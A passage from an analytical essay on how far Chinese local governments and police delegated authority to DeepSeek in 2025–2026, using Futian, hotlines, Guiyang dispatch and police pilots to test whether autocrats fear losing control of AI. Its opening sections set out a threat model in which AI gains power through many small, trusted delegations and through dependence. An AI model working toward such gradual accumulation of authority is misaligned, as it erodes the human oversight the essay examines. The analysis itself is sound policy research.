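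The most serious omission is that officials rarely hand an AI a great deal of power all at once, but may do so through many small decisions that each look safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a sequence in which AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, later run complex projects, and eventually supervise whole departments. At each step, people hand over a little more because it saves time or money. The paper's account concerns companies and armies, which must keep up with their competitors. A district complaints office is under less pressure, but its staff may also be less likely to ask where the sequence leads.

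The argument that a series of safe steps can end somewhere dangerous depends on the official making a mistake along the way. If he correctly counted the risk that each step added, and each was worth taking, then the whole series would be worth taking too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he reaches autonomous command of armed units by adding one new power a year for twenty years. Each adds 1 to the yearly benefit and 0.0005 to the yearly chance of losing control, while the loss stays at 10,000. The totals are the same as in the table, a benefit of 20 and a chance of 0.01.

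Each new power adds an expected loss of 5 for a benefit of 1, so an official who knew the odds would refuse the first one. But he doesn't know them, and he judges each step by whether anything has gone wrong so far. He has about a 91% chance of keeping control through the first nineteen years, so he will probably reach the last and most dangerous step without a failure and take that as proof that the system is safe.

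A good record also builds trust. Harari thinks the only thing an algorithm still needs to take over an authoritarian regime is enough trust from "the people higher up", and thousands of accurate summaries and harmless memos could build it. This complicates the second reading, because the same uneventful use that makes early 2025 a poor test of the claim could make officials less careful later.

Dependence can stop an official from withdrawing a system even when he sees the danger. Suppose he finally works out that the armed units carry an expected loss of 100 against a benefit of 20. If his army has forgotten how to fight without them, and withdrawing them would mean a loss of 90, then keeping them is worth 110 to him, the benefit of 20 plus the 90 he avoids losing. That exceeds the expected loss of 100, so he keeps them, though he would have refused the same system at the start.

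Some officials planned in early 2025 to expand their use of DeepSeek in stages. China Daily reported that Hohhot's data bureau meant to add work from other departments gradually once the hotline was running. In Zhengzhou, a provincial capital in central China, Party secretary An Wei told all officials on 15 February to master models like DeepSeek and use them to help make decisions. But wider use does not by itself give a model more authority. The argument about gradual change becomes relevant when clerks stop reading the replies a program suggests, or when the office lets the program send them itself.

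### The facts that divide the readings

Much depends on how much authority officials delegated. If DeepSeek closed complaints or sent out emergency crews without anyone's approval, then officials took a risk, contrary to the second reading. If a person checked everything it produced, we can infer little about fear from the rush. It also matters whether the person really checked, given what Weber expects of tired officers with a "confirm" button. Officers also cannot overrule a system's decision not to alert them, because they never hear about it. Weber writes that City Brain, an urban management system that Alibaba installed in Hangzhou in 2016, might not alert the police to a protest that it rates as too small.

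DeepSeek can do more harm in police work than in other government work. A poor summary in a case file may make an innocent person a suspect, while one in a district office may delay a road repair. Police who used DeepSeek for paperwork were doing much the same as other civil servants. If they let it choose whom to investigate, the second reading would be much harder to defend, although even then the danger might come from its mistakes rather than from anyone losing control of it.

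The restraint claim is about autocrats, so it matters who decided to adopt DeepSeek. An order from Beijing would be evidence about the national leadership's fears. If district officials acted on their own to impress their superiors, they were like the subordinate in the example, and their haste is compatible with the national leadership being afraid.

Safeguards are evidence of fear only if they guard against the thing feared. Rules that keep secrets off a server or stop a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen protect the Party from leaks and embarrassment. Limits on what a system may do without approval, or a guaranteed way to shut it down, would better support the restraint claim. Even these could come from an ordinary wish to avoid errors, so officials' stated reasons for them matter too.

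The most direct test is whether officials became more careful as systems gained autonomy. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese military researchers who favour DeepSeek also want oversight that preserves human authority. The narrow version of the claim predicts this caution in high-stakes work. But researchers' recommendations do not bind the people who buy and use the systems. If those people were as casual about giving AI agents the power to act as district offices were about installing document assistants, even the narrow version would be hard to defend.

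## What local governments let DeepSeek do

Civilian agencies seem to have given DeepSeek very little authority in 2025. It answered questions, drafted documents, sorted complaints and made suggestions, but in most cases an official made the decision. This supports the view that DeepSeek's rapid adoption hardly tests the restraint claim. In a few uses, however, officials played only a small part or a bad suggestion could do serious harm. Almost all the evidence comes from the agencies or their suppliers.

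### Futian's 70 accounts

Futian district's "AI employees", the best-documented case, were 70 user accounts belonging to 35 government units, according to Modern Express. The district sorted their work into 11 categories, including document processing, emergency management and attracting investment, and listed 240 "scenarios" in which staff could use them. A scenario is a type of task, so the count does not measure how often staff performed them. Staff could choose modules for a daily digest of residents' concerns, for labour arbitration awards, or for the foreign affairs office's talking points.

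According to Global Times, the system ran on the full-size R1 and drew on 120 million pieces of government data from the past decade, including regulations, service guides and old cases. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. Such software finds the stored passages closest in meaning to an official's request and gives them to the model with the request. The model then relies less on its training data, but its output can still misrepresent a passage or include made-up information.

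In a labour dispute from February 2025, for example, a man named Hu applied for arbitration over compensation for a leg he had broken at work. Staff uploaded the hearing transcript, an assessment of his capacity to work, and the official finding that the injury was work-related. The system looked up the relevant rules and picked out the main points for the award, including the amounts of compensation. Staff checked and adjusted these, arranged the layout and clicked a button to produce the document. Li Xiaoming, who coordinates the use of the model in Futian, said the AI produced only a first draft, which a person had to review and revise. Under China's labour arbitration law, the arbitrator then signs the award and the arbitration commission stamps it.

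The process took no more than four minutes, compared with over four hours when staff did all the copying, searching and typing by hand, according to a Xinhua report in the Zhoushan Evening News. Another Futian official, Gao Zeng, said the system could generate such a document in one second, presumably counting only the time after the final click.

If the four minutes included the checking, as the report implies, staff had very little time to compare the draft with a hearing transcript and two official assessments, though they may already have known the case well. The program selected which facts and amounts to show them, so if it took the wrong wage or injury grade from the files, a hurried official could approve an award for the wrong sum.

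Futian also used the system to draft administrative penalties. An official uploads the case records and gets a draft within seconds, but accounts differ on what those records are. According to Sixth Tone, they are records of the case discussion, which suggests that officials had considered the case before the model wrote anything. The Legislative Council Secretariat describes them as written statements and testimony. If so, the draft could be the first summary of the facts that the deciding official reads, and could influence the official's view of them. Under Futian's rules, the draft has no effect until a human supervisor confirms it.

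### What Futian's figures measure

The district published its efficiency figures on WeChat on 15 February 2025, and newspapers repeated them widely. A district spokeswoman, Jin Yingzi, also gave several of them to China Daily (Wang, 2025, *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*). For most of the figures, it is hard to tell exactly what the district measured.

| Futian's figure | What it seems to measure | What is missing |
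|---|---|---|
| Over 95% accuracy in correcting formats | How well the program fixes the layout of documents | How many documents, and what counts as accurate |
| 90% less review time | How long staff spend checking documents | The original time, and whether the new time includes checking the program's work |
| Error rate below 5% | Probably the format figure again, stated the other way round | The kind of error |
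| Accuracy in routing complaints up from 70% to 95% | The share of complaints sent to the right office | Whether staff or older software scored the 70% |
| Five days cut to a few minutes | The time needed to produce a customised document | The type of document, and what took up the five days |
| On-time completion up 25% | How often departments finish assigned tasks by the deadline | The period, and whether the rise is in per cent or percentage points |

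The format figure measures layout, so a document that seems perfect by that measure can still have the wrong content, such as a penalty notice that names the wrong person. The figure could mean that the program fixes 95% of individual faults or that 95% of documents end up with no faults. If each document starts with 20 faults and the program has a 95% chance of fixing each one, the chance that it fixes all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Nearly two-thirds of the documents would still contain a fault, compared with 5% under the second meaning. Staff would need to check far more carefully under the first meaning, which would reduce the time saved on review.

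The meaning of the five-day figure changed as it spread. Global Times applied it to "personalized content generation", while in Wang's article it is the time needed to generate a government circular. If the five days included waiting for colleagues to comment or a superior to approve the text, drafting faster would not remove most of the delay.

Futian also published its figures 26 days after R1's release and only five days after Shenzhen finished installing the model on the city's cloud, which was hardly enough time to find out whether departments were meeting more of their deadlines. Some of the improvements may have come from the Pangu-based system that Futian had run since 2023, or from short trials.

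No outside check of the figures seems to be public. The Legislative Council Secretariat's fact sheet repeats several of them as reported, so it doesn't independently confirm them. CAICT's February 2026 report adds that Futian cut labour costs on hotline work by over half and handled residents' requests over 80% more efficiently. Futian's data bureau and Huawei, which makes Pangu, supplied that entry, and both had an interest in a good result.

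The figures may still be roughly right, since language models are good at fixing layouts and filling in standard documents. An outside evaluator could give staff a random sample of cases, let half the staff use the system, and compare the time taken and the errors left in the final documents. It would also help to know how many of Futian's arbitration awards the courts later overturned. Shenzhen's intermediate court has published figures closer to this for a different AI system, which it introduced in 2024, before R1 existed. By March 2025 the court's appeal rate had fallen 24% and its cases closed 38 days sooner on average, according to the Secretariat. These are probably the court's own figures, and the fall may have had other causes, but an appeal rate reflects how people reacted to the decisions.

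### Longgang, Ordos and the complaint hotlines

Longgang made its version of R1 available to more than 20,000 civil servants, far more people than had access in Futian. According to the Secretariat, the district had a cluster of ten models and 40 AI applications, including a writing assistant and a tool for referring residents' complaints to the right office. It also put a DeepSeek assistant for businesses on WeChat, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Wide access matters mainly because the same fault can appear in many offices at once.

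Ordos let the model do even less. China Daily reported that staff could chat with it and use it to filter queries and correct errors in documents. The data bureau also let districts and townships connect their own databases. In February 2025, Ordos was still planning to have the model answer residents' questions and explain policies to them.

Local governments also used DeepSeek on the 12345 hotlines, which residents call with complaints and questions. In Liaoning, the hotline used it to decide which department should take the lead on complaints that involved several. The hotline's technical head, Zhang Shijia, said in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025) that staff had chosen correctly about 85% of the time, and that this rose to over 95% with DeepSeek.

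Unlike most of Futian's figures, this one has a clear human baseline, though it comes from the person who runs the system. Futian started from 70%, well below Liaoning's staff, even though Liaoning's figure covers complaints that seem harder to route. The two places may have counted mistakes differently. According to an entry in CAICT's 2026 report, routing accuracy in the Guiyang area rose from 78% to 91%. The entry, which a local state company and Huawei supplied, gives the accuracy of a related task as over 97% in one sentence and 90% in the next. Routing probably improved in all three places, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

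Another of Liaoning's figures was reported first as a forecast and then as a result. On 19 February 2025, Global Times reported that the hotline expected to organise data 20 times as efficiently as people could. On 5 March, Ma's article, citing the local government, said the hotline had already achieved the 20-fold increase. Staff may have measured it in those two weeks, but neither article mentions a test.

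Sorting complaints gives a model somewhat more influence than drafting does, because it affects who sees a complaint and how soon. Mistakes are usually easy to fix, since a department that receives a complaint meant for another has good reason to send it back. If the software wrongly marks a complaint as a duplicate, the complaint could be lost without anyone noticing, though there is no evidence that Liaoning let DeepSeek mark duplicates.

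Hohhot adds little, because its use of DeepSeek on the hotline was still only a plan.

### Emergency dispatch in Guiyang

Guiyang included DeepSeek in a system for dispatching emergency services, where a mistake could be fatal. Thome reported that in March 2025, about seven weeks after R1's release, senior city official Liu Ning claimed it could help save lives by recommending initial first aid.

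Thome writes that the system "uses AI to deploy emergency services", which could mean that the software sends ambulances by itself or helps a dispatcher send them. Liu claimed only that the system made recommendations. It is also unclear whether the first-aid advice went to the dispatcher, who could reject it, or straight to the caller.

Even a dispatcher may have trouble rejecting bad advice in time. If someone collapses and stops breathing, the caller needs to start chest compressions at once. If the software misclassified this as fainting and recommended rest, the delay could kill the patient. A dispatcher has to judge the advice while a frightened person is on the line, with much less time than a clerk in Ordos has to check a memo. So the system may have had more influence in practice than the word "recommend" suggests.

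Thome gives no test results for the dispatch system. She found no widespread reports of outages or failures in local governments' AI services by the end of March. But most of them were only weeks old, and a wrong suggestion on one call would probably not make the news.

Guiyang was willing to try DeepSeek in emergency work almost as quickly as other cities tried it on paperwork, which is evidence that officials don't always become more cautious when the stakes rise. The case is weaker evidence about officials' fear of losing control, because the obvious danger was that the model would give bad advice.

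### Ranking the uses by authority

These uses fall roughly into five levels of delegated authority.

| Level | What the system does | Examples from 2025 | Who normally decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Gives information | Longgang's assistant for businesses, Guiyang's chatbot | The person who asked |
| Drafting | Writes or corrects a document | Futian's awards and penalties, Ordos's error correction | The official who approves it |
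| Sorting | Chooses a category or department | Hotlines in Liaoning and Futian | Hotline staff or the receiving department |
| Recommending | Proposes what to do | First aid in Guiyang, risk warnings in Changsha | A dispatcher or manager |
| Acting | Carries out a decision | No clear case involving DeepSeek | Nobody, unless something goes wrong |

The evidence from civilian agencies shows DeepSeek making recommendations at most. Besides Guiyang, the central Chinese city of Changsha announced a system to analyse city data in real time, warn of risks such as fires and traffic jams, and support commanding officials, according to Global Times. The announcement describes the system's capabilities but does not show that any official followed its advice.

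Futian's complaint routing may have gone further. The district said that its software assigned each complaint to the responsible unit within about a second, which freed people for "more important things". The district's rules seem to require a supervisor to confirm each assignment first, but it is hard to see how anyone could have done so if the software was that fast. The supervisor may have approved assignments in batches, or the district may not have regarded routing as a decision. If nobody approved the assignments, the software was acting on its own, though it only forwarded complaints, and the receiving office could send them back.

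Shenzhen's city hotline had also replaced people with AI for follow-up calls to residents, according to the Secretariat. The calls are a minor example of AI taking action, since probably nobody approves each one, but the fact sheet does not connect them to DeepSeek.

Chatbots for the public are another awkward case, because answering questions is at the bottom of the table but is not always the safest use. An official can check an answer before acting on it, but a resident may rely on a wrong answer because it comes from the government, and no official sees it first. Shenzhen's public assistant, Shen Xiao i, runs on DeepSeek and draws on more than 90,000 policy documents and 680,000 questions and answers. It was close to 90% accurate in tests, so roughly one answer in ten was wrong. Someone wrongly told that she doesn't qualify for a benefit may never apply for it.

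CAICT's December 2025 report on AI agents, written with Peking University, likewise describes large models in Chinese government as mainly giving advice and unable to carry out tasks. It describes agents as still at an early stage, with many scattered trials and little large-scale use. Even some systems called "agents" had modest roles, such as one in Guangzhou's Huangpu district that covered more than 2,000 government services but mainly interpreted residents' questions and advised them. Futian went further in March 2026, when it released a new version of its AI employee that *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) describes as a more autonomous "executor".

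Caution was probably not the only reason local governments gave DeepSeek little authority in 2025. R1 could write a good draft, but it could not send out a patrol or issue a fine until somebody connected it to software that did. Wang Lei, whose company builds government applications on top of DeepSeek, told Ma that the real gains in efficiency came only after agencies had adapted the model to local policies and tested it at length. Wang had a product to sell, but his point could explain why offices that had had the model for only a few weeks used it mostly for text, and they might have delegated more if it had been easier.

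### How much officials used it

However much formal authority a system has, its influence depends on people using it. The best evidence on use comes from CAICT's February 2026 report, which includes figures from several cities about a year after the rush to adopt DeepSeek began. Local agencies and their suppliers provided the figures. The entries from Beijing, Yantai and Nanjing do not mention DeepSeek, so they show only how much people used government AI tools in general.

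Beijing's figures are the largest. Its online office platform had more than 700,000 users, over half of them active each day. But the platform also handles messages, meetings and more than 600 other applications, so officials who open it to read a message count as active even if they never use the AI tools.

The city of Yantai's report on an AI tool for writing and checking official documents gives a better idea of how often people chose to use AI. The city opened the tool to all its departments, but users had logged in only a little over 5,000 times since the launch. Fifty people logging in every working day would reach that total in about five months. This is very light use for a tool trained on more than eight million documents and available to a whole city government. The city also reported that the tool's review efficiency was 83% higher than that of people working alone, but this matters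 little if few people use it.

Residents of Nanjing used their city's AI assistant more often, over 1.68 million times between its launch and 12 December 2025. The app that contains it has nearly four million active users a month, so this is still fewer than one use for every two monthly users.

Futian has published even less about use. Soon after the launch, Li said the question he heard most each day was how to operate the "AI employees". He took this as a good sign because it meant staff were trying them, but it also suggests that many were still beginners when the district announced its results. Some doubted the whole idea, and one local worker asked Xinhua whether a program that made things up could understand what residents wanted, and who would be responsible when it went wrong.

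Light use would weaken both readings of the rush to adopt DeepSeek. Officials who installed the tool and then ignored it took little risk, so their speed is weak evidence about their fears. They also had little chance to get used to approving whatever it produced. CAICT recommends that governments bring in outside evaluators and measure whether AI reduces the workload of local staff. Until Futian does something similar, or at least counts the documents, outsiders cannot tell how many arbitration awards its 70 accounts produced.

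## What the police used DeepSeek for

Judging by the cases they made public, police forces used DeepSeek in 2025 much as civilian offices did, to look up laws, answer residents' questions and draft reports. Some forces also used it to forecast where crime or other trouble might occur. No force is known to have let DeepSeek detain anyone. But the evidence is weaker than for civilian offices, and many claims about "AI policing" in China concern cameras or older software unrelated to DeepSeek.

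### The first announcements

At least four police forces had linked DeepSeek to their own work by mid-April 2025.

| Police force | Date of the notice or article | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Chengdu, capital of Sichuan province | 20 February | Connected DeepSeek to its data centres to help with police work |
| A police station in Nanchang, capital of Jiangxi province | 27 February | Looked up laws during a family's housing dispute |
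| Huludao, a city in Liaoning | 17 March | Held a meeting on how to use the model |
| Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing | 19 April | Answered residents' questions on WeChat |

The first three cases come from *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* (2025), a Jamestown Foundation article that cites police notices. The fourth comes from *DeepSeek“智”变永川* (2025), a feature in a local newspaper. Four is a minimum, since other forces may have announced their use of DeepSeek on their own social media accounts or installed it without telling anyone. Still, four cases are few for a country with thousands of public security bureaus, and one of them is only a meeting.

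In Nanchang, officers mediating between relatives used DeepSeek roughly like a search engine, to look up the relevant law. Their station said this had "added a touch of warmth" to the community's harmony and stability. The main danger was that the model would cite a law that didn't exist or didn't apply, and the family would believe it because it came from a police officer.

Chengdu's announcement could matter much more, depending on what its data centres held. Zhejiang province's "Police Cloud", for example, held more than 600 categories of data by late 2019, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a guide to AI in criminal justice. During the 2016 G20 summit in Hangzhou, the provincial capital, police could use a person's national ID number to find medical records, deliveries, hotel stays and travel companions. A language model connected to such records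 could let any officer ask in plain words for information that once took a trained analyst to find. Chengdu said its system was for helping with police work, which leaves unclear whether officers could search records like these or only regulations.

Yongchuan's police bureau described its system in the most detail. Its staff sorted common enquiries into more than 100 types and worked with a local telecommunications company to build a database of answers for DeepSeek to draw on. A resident whose car was blocked in could ask what to do and get the relevant law, a text message to send to the other driver and the location of the nearest traffic police post. The service had answered nearly 3,000 enquiries, and the bureau reported that 95% of users were satisfied.

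An officer, Xiang Kezhao, also said that queues at the police service counters had shrunk by nearly 40%, freeing more officers for investigations and patrols. R1 had been out for 89 days, so the service must have averaged at least 33 answers a day. That might well shorten queues in one district, though the article doesn't give the earlier waiting times. This use of DeepSeek was customer service, and would have been much the same at a tax office.

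*A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* suggests that some local experiments with DeepSeek were attempts to attract attention and may have been more symbolic than substantial. Li and colleagues similarly complained that some places exaggerated their publicity. Police forces had a further reason to advertise their use of DeepSeek. Beijing wanted local governments to adopt AI and keep society stable, and a police station that used DeepSeek to settle a family quarrel could claim to be doing both.

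### From "no evidence" to pilots

When Thome wrote on 28 March 2025, she knew of no evidence that DeepSeek was being used for surveillance. Three of the four forces in the table had already made announcements by then, but these don't necessarily contradict her. One was about looking up housing law and another was about a meeting, neither of which is surveillance. It is uncertain whether the third, from Chengdu, involved surveillance.

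That October, Cheung and Lau reported pilots for merging case data, writing reports and advising officers. Their source was a 2025 journal article by Liu Chang and He Fugang about using large models in on-the-spot policing. Cheung and Lau also said that police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much of officers' use was drafting.

Police use of DeepSeek probably grew between March and October, but perhaps less quickly than the two findings suggest. Neither article gives a count of police forces, and academic journals take months to publish, so some of what Cheung and Lau reported in October may already have been happening in the spring, when Thome was writing.

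The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes two more ambitious uses. In the south-western province of Yunnan, police used DeepSeek to develop a model that predicts risks to public safety from past incidents, people's movements and the location of important venues. For instance, it might forecast more thefts around a shopping district during a holiday, and police would then send more patrols there. In the central province of Hubei, police fed case files, incident reports, hotline complaints and trending public concerns into a DeepSeek-based system to find "hidden risks" and intervene early.

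The Hubei system is the more worrying of the two because its warnings are harder to check. Police can compare a forecast of thefts with later thefts, but a "hidden risk" drawn from complaints may be a group of unpaid workers planning to petition the government. If police visit the workers and no protest follows, the police can say the visit prevented one and the workers can say they never planned one, so the lack of a protest doesn't show whether the system was accurate.

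It is also unclear how much of the forecasting DeepSeek did. "Using DeepSeek to develop a prediction model" could mean that DeepSeek sorted incident reports by place, time and type of crime, and an ordinary statistical program then estimated where thefts would rise. It could also mean that DeepSeek helped engineers write the code, or that officers asked it directly for a forecast. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice cites a provincial government website for its Yunnan account and the Chinese news portal Sina for its Hubei account, both from June 2025, but gives no accuracy figures for either system.

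### DeepSeek, other language models and cameras

Evidence about Chinese police AI falls into three classes, and only the first bears directly on the rush to adopt DeepSeek.

| Class | Examples | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek named | Nanchang, Chengdu, Yongchuan, Yunnan, Hubei | Finds laws, answers questions, sorts reports, helps with forecasts |
| Another language model, or an unnamed one | Haizhou, Huaibei | Helps write statements, organises case files, analyses data |
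| Computer vision only | The Skynet and Sharp Eyes camera networks | Recognises faces and tracks people |

Computer vision software identifies what is in pictures or video. The surveillance programs Skynet, which operates mainly in large cities, and Sharp Eyes, which has covered rural and semi-urban areas since 2015, were in use long before DeepSeek released R1. They show that Chinese police want AI for surveillance, but not how police used DeepSeek.

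Some well-known successes of Chinese "AI police" also came before R1. A police team in Kunshan, Jiangsu, has used AI since May 2023 to detect fraud and other crimes, with more than 220 models built on a decade of data. On 10 January 2025, ten days before DeepSeek released R1, its deputy captain told Xinhua that it had helped solve 609 telephone and online fraud cases and recover over 32.4 million yuan.

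The second class includes two cases from 2026. One is from Haizhou, a district of Lianyungang, also in Jiangsu, which is unrelated to Guangzhou's Haizhu district. Haizhou's police chose more than 30 officers to build their own AI tools, according to Ziniu News's *连云港海州公安* (2026), and had 65 tools by November 2026. One tool helps officers take interview statements, and the force reported that taking them now took half as long. Organising case files became 70% more efficient, and the rate at which cases came back for further investigation fell by 30%.

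Drafting with such tools is riskier in a police station than in most offices because a statement is evidence. Even software with no delegated authority can change what a statement means. If a suspect says "I pushed past him" and the software shortens this to "I pushed him", the record now describes an assault. The suspect can read the statement before signing it, but a frightened or tired person may overlook the missing word, and so may the officer if the software has halved the interview time.

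Haizhou's larger claim is much less convincing. The article credits "smart policing" with helping to cut recorded crime in the district by an average of 9.6% a year over five years. But the campaign to build these tools started in May 2026, so they can't explain most of that fall.

Zhang Dake, a police officer in Huaibei, Anhui, has built several AI agents for different branches of the police, according to Anhui Daily's *数智警务守护一方平安* (2026). He also teaches a colleague with two years' experience to write programs with AI help. This colleague finished his first data analysis model in July 2026, and by late August public order officers across the city were widely using it. Neither article names the language model behind these tools. Some may run on DeepSeek, but by 2026 police could choose from many Chinese models.

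The Xiamen document that CSET translated proposes mostly harmless uses of AI, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers mark homework. Several entries, mainly from district governments, propose using AI for surveillance. A few entries in the document recommend DeepSeek. The document does not show that Xiamen's police were using DeepSeek to watch people, because the entries are requests and most name no model.

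### What a text model can do with video

Cheung and Lau write that police were building DeepSeek's "multimodal capabilities" into video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. Multimodal models process more than one kind of material, such as text and images. R1 processes only text, so it can't analyse video. DeepSeek has released other models that process images, but Cheung and Lau don't identify one that police connected to their cameras. Their main source for the claim is a 2025 policing journal article on what AI could contribute to video surveillance, using DeepSeek as the example.

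R1 could still be part of a video system. Suppose an officer is looking for an old man who left a market after six o'clock with a red bag. A vision model has already processed the footage and stored a short description of each person, with the time and place. The officer types a request in ordinary words, R1 turns it into search terms, and a database returns the clips whose descriptions match, which R1 could then summarise. R1 would make the system easier to use, but the vision model would do all the image analysis, and R1 could not detect its errors, such as a red bag recorded as brown.

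One report links DeepSeek to 230,000 cameras in a search for a missing person. That is the size of the camera network, and a text model could have helped with the search in the way described above. Without a police account of how the software worked, the report is not good evidence that DeepSeek analysed any footage.

In May 2026, the Financial Times provided better evidence of what police want from video by examining 12 tenders, or invitations for companies to bid. The buyers wanted to search footage by typing a description and to get alerts about people's behaviour. Budgets ran from about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district (roughly $140,000 to $1.4 million), which a district government could afford without much help from the provincial or national authorities.

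Behaviour alerts give the software more influence than text searches do. An officer running a text search has already chosen whom to look for, whereas alert software picks somebody out of a crowd and brings that person to an officer's attention. The tenders therefore suggest that some police wanted AI to do more without being asked than DeepSeek did in Nanchang or Yongchuan. But a tender shows only what a buyer hopes to get, and the system may arrive late, work badly or never arrive. A tender that does not name DeepSeek belongs in the second class at best.

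The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research institute in Canberra, found in December 2025 that China was using AI throughout criminal justice, from police surveillance to courts and prisons. This matters even if each program only assists an official, because each official may assume that somebody earlier in the process checked the facts. For example, a camera alert may lead to a police report, which another program summarises for a prosecutor, who consults a third program about the sentence. The finding covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's role.

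### What the police academies wrote

Chinese police academies and policing journals produced many articles on DeepSeek in 2025. These articles show what police researchers wanted, but their proposals are easy to mistake for working systems.

*How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025) comes closest to an evaluation. Lin, at the People's Public Security University of China in Beijing, compared a case of traditional police work with a case of modern work using DeepSeek. Lin reports "significant advantages" for DeepSeek in analysing incidents, assessing cases and planning officers' duties, and concludes that it made police work more accurate and efficient. Lin also names three obstacles: units that don't share data, algorithms that are hard to inspect, and security rules.

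A comparison of two cases can illustrate how a tool works but can't show that it caused the improvement. The modern case may have been easier, the officers may have been more experienced, or the force may have reorganised its work when it installed the software. To separate these effects from the tool's, a force could randomly assign many similar cases to officers with and without DeepSeek, then compare their speed and error rates. Lin recommends pilots and continuing assessment, which suggests that police had not yet established that the tool worked.

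The most ambitious proposal would let DeepSeek help decide which officers go to which incident. In *Research on the Construction of an Intelligent Agent for Precise Matching*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a dispatch agent with three layers. The first collects incident reports, pictures from the scene, officers' locations and the condition of their equipment. In the second, DeepSeek identifies the type of incident and how dangerous it is, and the system chooses officers and equipment. The third sends orders to officers' devices and reports the results back so the system can adjust later choices.

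The system ranks the possible choices with a formula:

F = w₁A + w₂B + w₃C

Here A is response time, B is how well the officer and equipment suit the incident, and C is the officer's current workload. The w's are the weights given to each factor, but the paper gives no values for them. It also doesn't explain how to convert the factors to a common scale, which any real system would need to do because a long response time should count against an officer.

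The weights can change which officer is sent. Suppose a man is threatening people with a knife, and each officer is scored from 0 to 1 on three factors, with higher being better. A patrol officer nearby scores 0.9 for speed, 0.4 for suitability and 0.5 for workload. A trained negotiator farther away scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. If speed has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the patrol officer ranks first, by 0.72 to 0.58. If suitability has the weight of 0.6 instead, the negotiator ranks first, by 0.74 to 0.52. Whoever sets the weights therefore partly decides who is sent to every future emergency, perhaps without having considered cases like this one.

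This design would delegate far more authority than police are known to have given DeepSeek. Ma and colleagues want a shift from "manual dispatch" to "intelligent decision-making", and they describe no step where a dispatcher approves the orders. Devices at the scene could also adjust the plan "within authorized boundaries", which the paper does not define.

But it is only a design, and the paper claims advantages in speed and accuracy without reporting a trial. An innovation programme for college students funded the work. As its reference for DeepSeek, the paper cites a 2017 article on the Transformer, the general design behind most language models. That article was published before DeepSeek existed. One author is at the public security bureau in Changzhou and the rest are at Nanjing Police University, so a working police force at least took an interest. The paper also acknowledges that poor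 data could distort the choices and that a decision may be hard to trace for legal purposes.

The paper's description of existing systems is more useful as evidence. According to Ma and colleagues, the "Police Brain" projects in provinces such as Zhejiang and Guangdong had connected their data in real time but mostly automated routine procedures, and fell short of "genuine intelligent matching". They had a reason to make current systems look backward, since they were proposing a better one. Still, these researchers inside the police system evidently did not think AI was already dispatching officers.

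The other articles that Cheung and Lau cite vary in how close they are to practice. One, in a security industry magazine, praises DeepSeek's potential to find trouble spots from traffic, online behaviour and population data. Another, in the journal of Guangzhou's police college, makes a "theoretical" case that DeepSeek can increase the police's "combat power". Both suggest enthusiasm among police researchers, which may lead to real systems later, but neither title mentions a test.

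### Could any system detain or charge someone?

No public evidence shows that any DeepSeek system could detain a person, bring a charge or use force without an official's decision. In China the police can detain suspects, but prosecutors approve formal arrests and bring charges. Prosecutors also adopted DeepSeek, again in an advisory role. In February 2025 prosecutors in Tianjin's Jinghai district installed a 70-billion-parameter version, about a tenth the size of the full R1, and trained it on case data. For dangerous driving cases, the model compares earlier cases and suggests a range of sentences and fines for the prosecutor to consider, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* (2025). CSET's translation of the national guidelines also describes "assisted law enforcement" as help for officers.

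The closest case to independent action by the software was in Kunshan, where the police team's system blocked a fraudulent transfer of 500,000 yuan within ten minutes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The institute doesn't specify whether the software stopped the payment itself or an officer told the bank to do so, and it doesn't connect the system to DeepSeek. If the software did act alone, its action was reversible, since a bank can release a payment stopped by mistake.

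Police may have given DeepSeek more authority in secret. They have their own network, and they would have little reason to publicize a system that picked people to detain. But such a system would have to be much more advanced than anything in the announcements, and the police researchers who wrote about DeepSeek in 2025 were still proposing such systems as future projects.

Software that only raises alerts can still strongly influence what officers do, partly because officers may face more blame for ignoring an alert than for acting on a wrong one. Suppose that one alert in 50 is right, and that an officer expects ignoring a correct alert to bring him 100 times as much trouble as stopping and questioning someone. On average, ignoring an alert then brings him twice as much trouble as acting on it (100 ÷ 50 = 2). He will stop everyone the system flags, though he knows that 49 out of 50 have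 done nothing, so the software in effect chooses whom he stops even though he makes every decision himself.

Forecasts can also create the evidence that seems to confirm them. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 thefts in a year, and police record 30 in the one they patrol often and 15 in the one they seldom visit. A program trained on these records will estimate that the first neighbourhood has twice as much theft and recommend more patrols there. Police then record still more thefts in that neighbourhood, which makes the next year's forecast more lopsided. Yunnan's system uses past incidents and guides patrols, so it could have this problem, although there is no public evidence on whether it does.

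The most serious example comes from Xinjiang, where police use an older system with no known connection to DeepSeek, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It flags people as suspicious for things such as having "too many" children, keeping an unusual amount of fuel in a car, or using a VPN, which hides what a person does online. Police have used its alerts as grounds for detention, according to the Oxford Institute. An officer still carries out the detention, but if the alert counts as the reason, he no longer needs evidence of wrongdoing.

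An official's review may protect people better if the official thinks about the case before seeing DeepSeek's answer. In Zhanhua, a district in the eastern province of Shandong, the justice bureau uses DeepSeek when it reviews complaints against government decisions. Global Times reports that staff analyse each case and draft a decision themselves, with some help from DeepSeek in finding laws and precedents. They then remove private information and ask the model to criticise the draft, which lets them compare its answer with a view they already hold. A Jinghai prosecutor who sees a suggested sentence before forming a view may find it harder to disagree, and a police officer who receives an alert has usually had no chance to form a view beforehand.

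## Who decided to adopt DeepSeek, and why so fast

City and district officials seem to have made most of the early decisions to install DeepSeek. Beijing had been urging local governments to use AI for almost a year, but no central order to adopt DeepSeek is publicly known. The restraint claim therefore depends on how far the national leadership encouraged the rush rather than merely allowing it.

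### What Beijing asked for, and when

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
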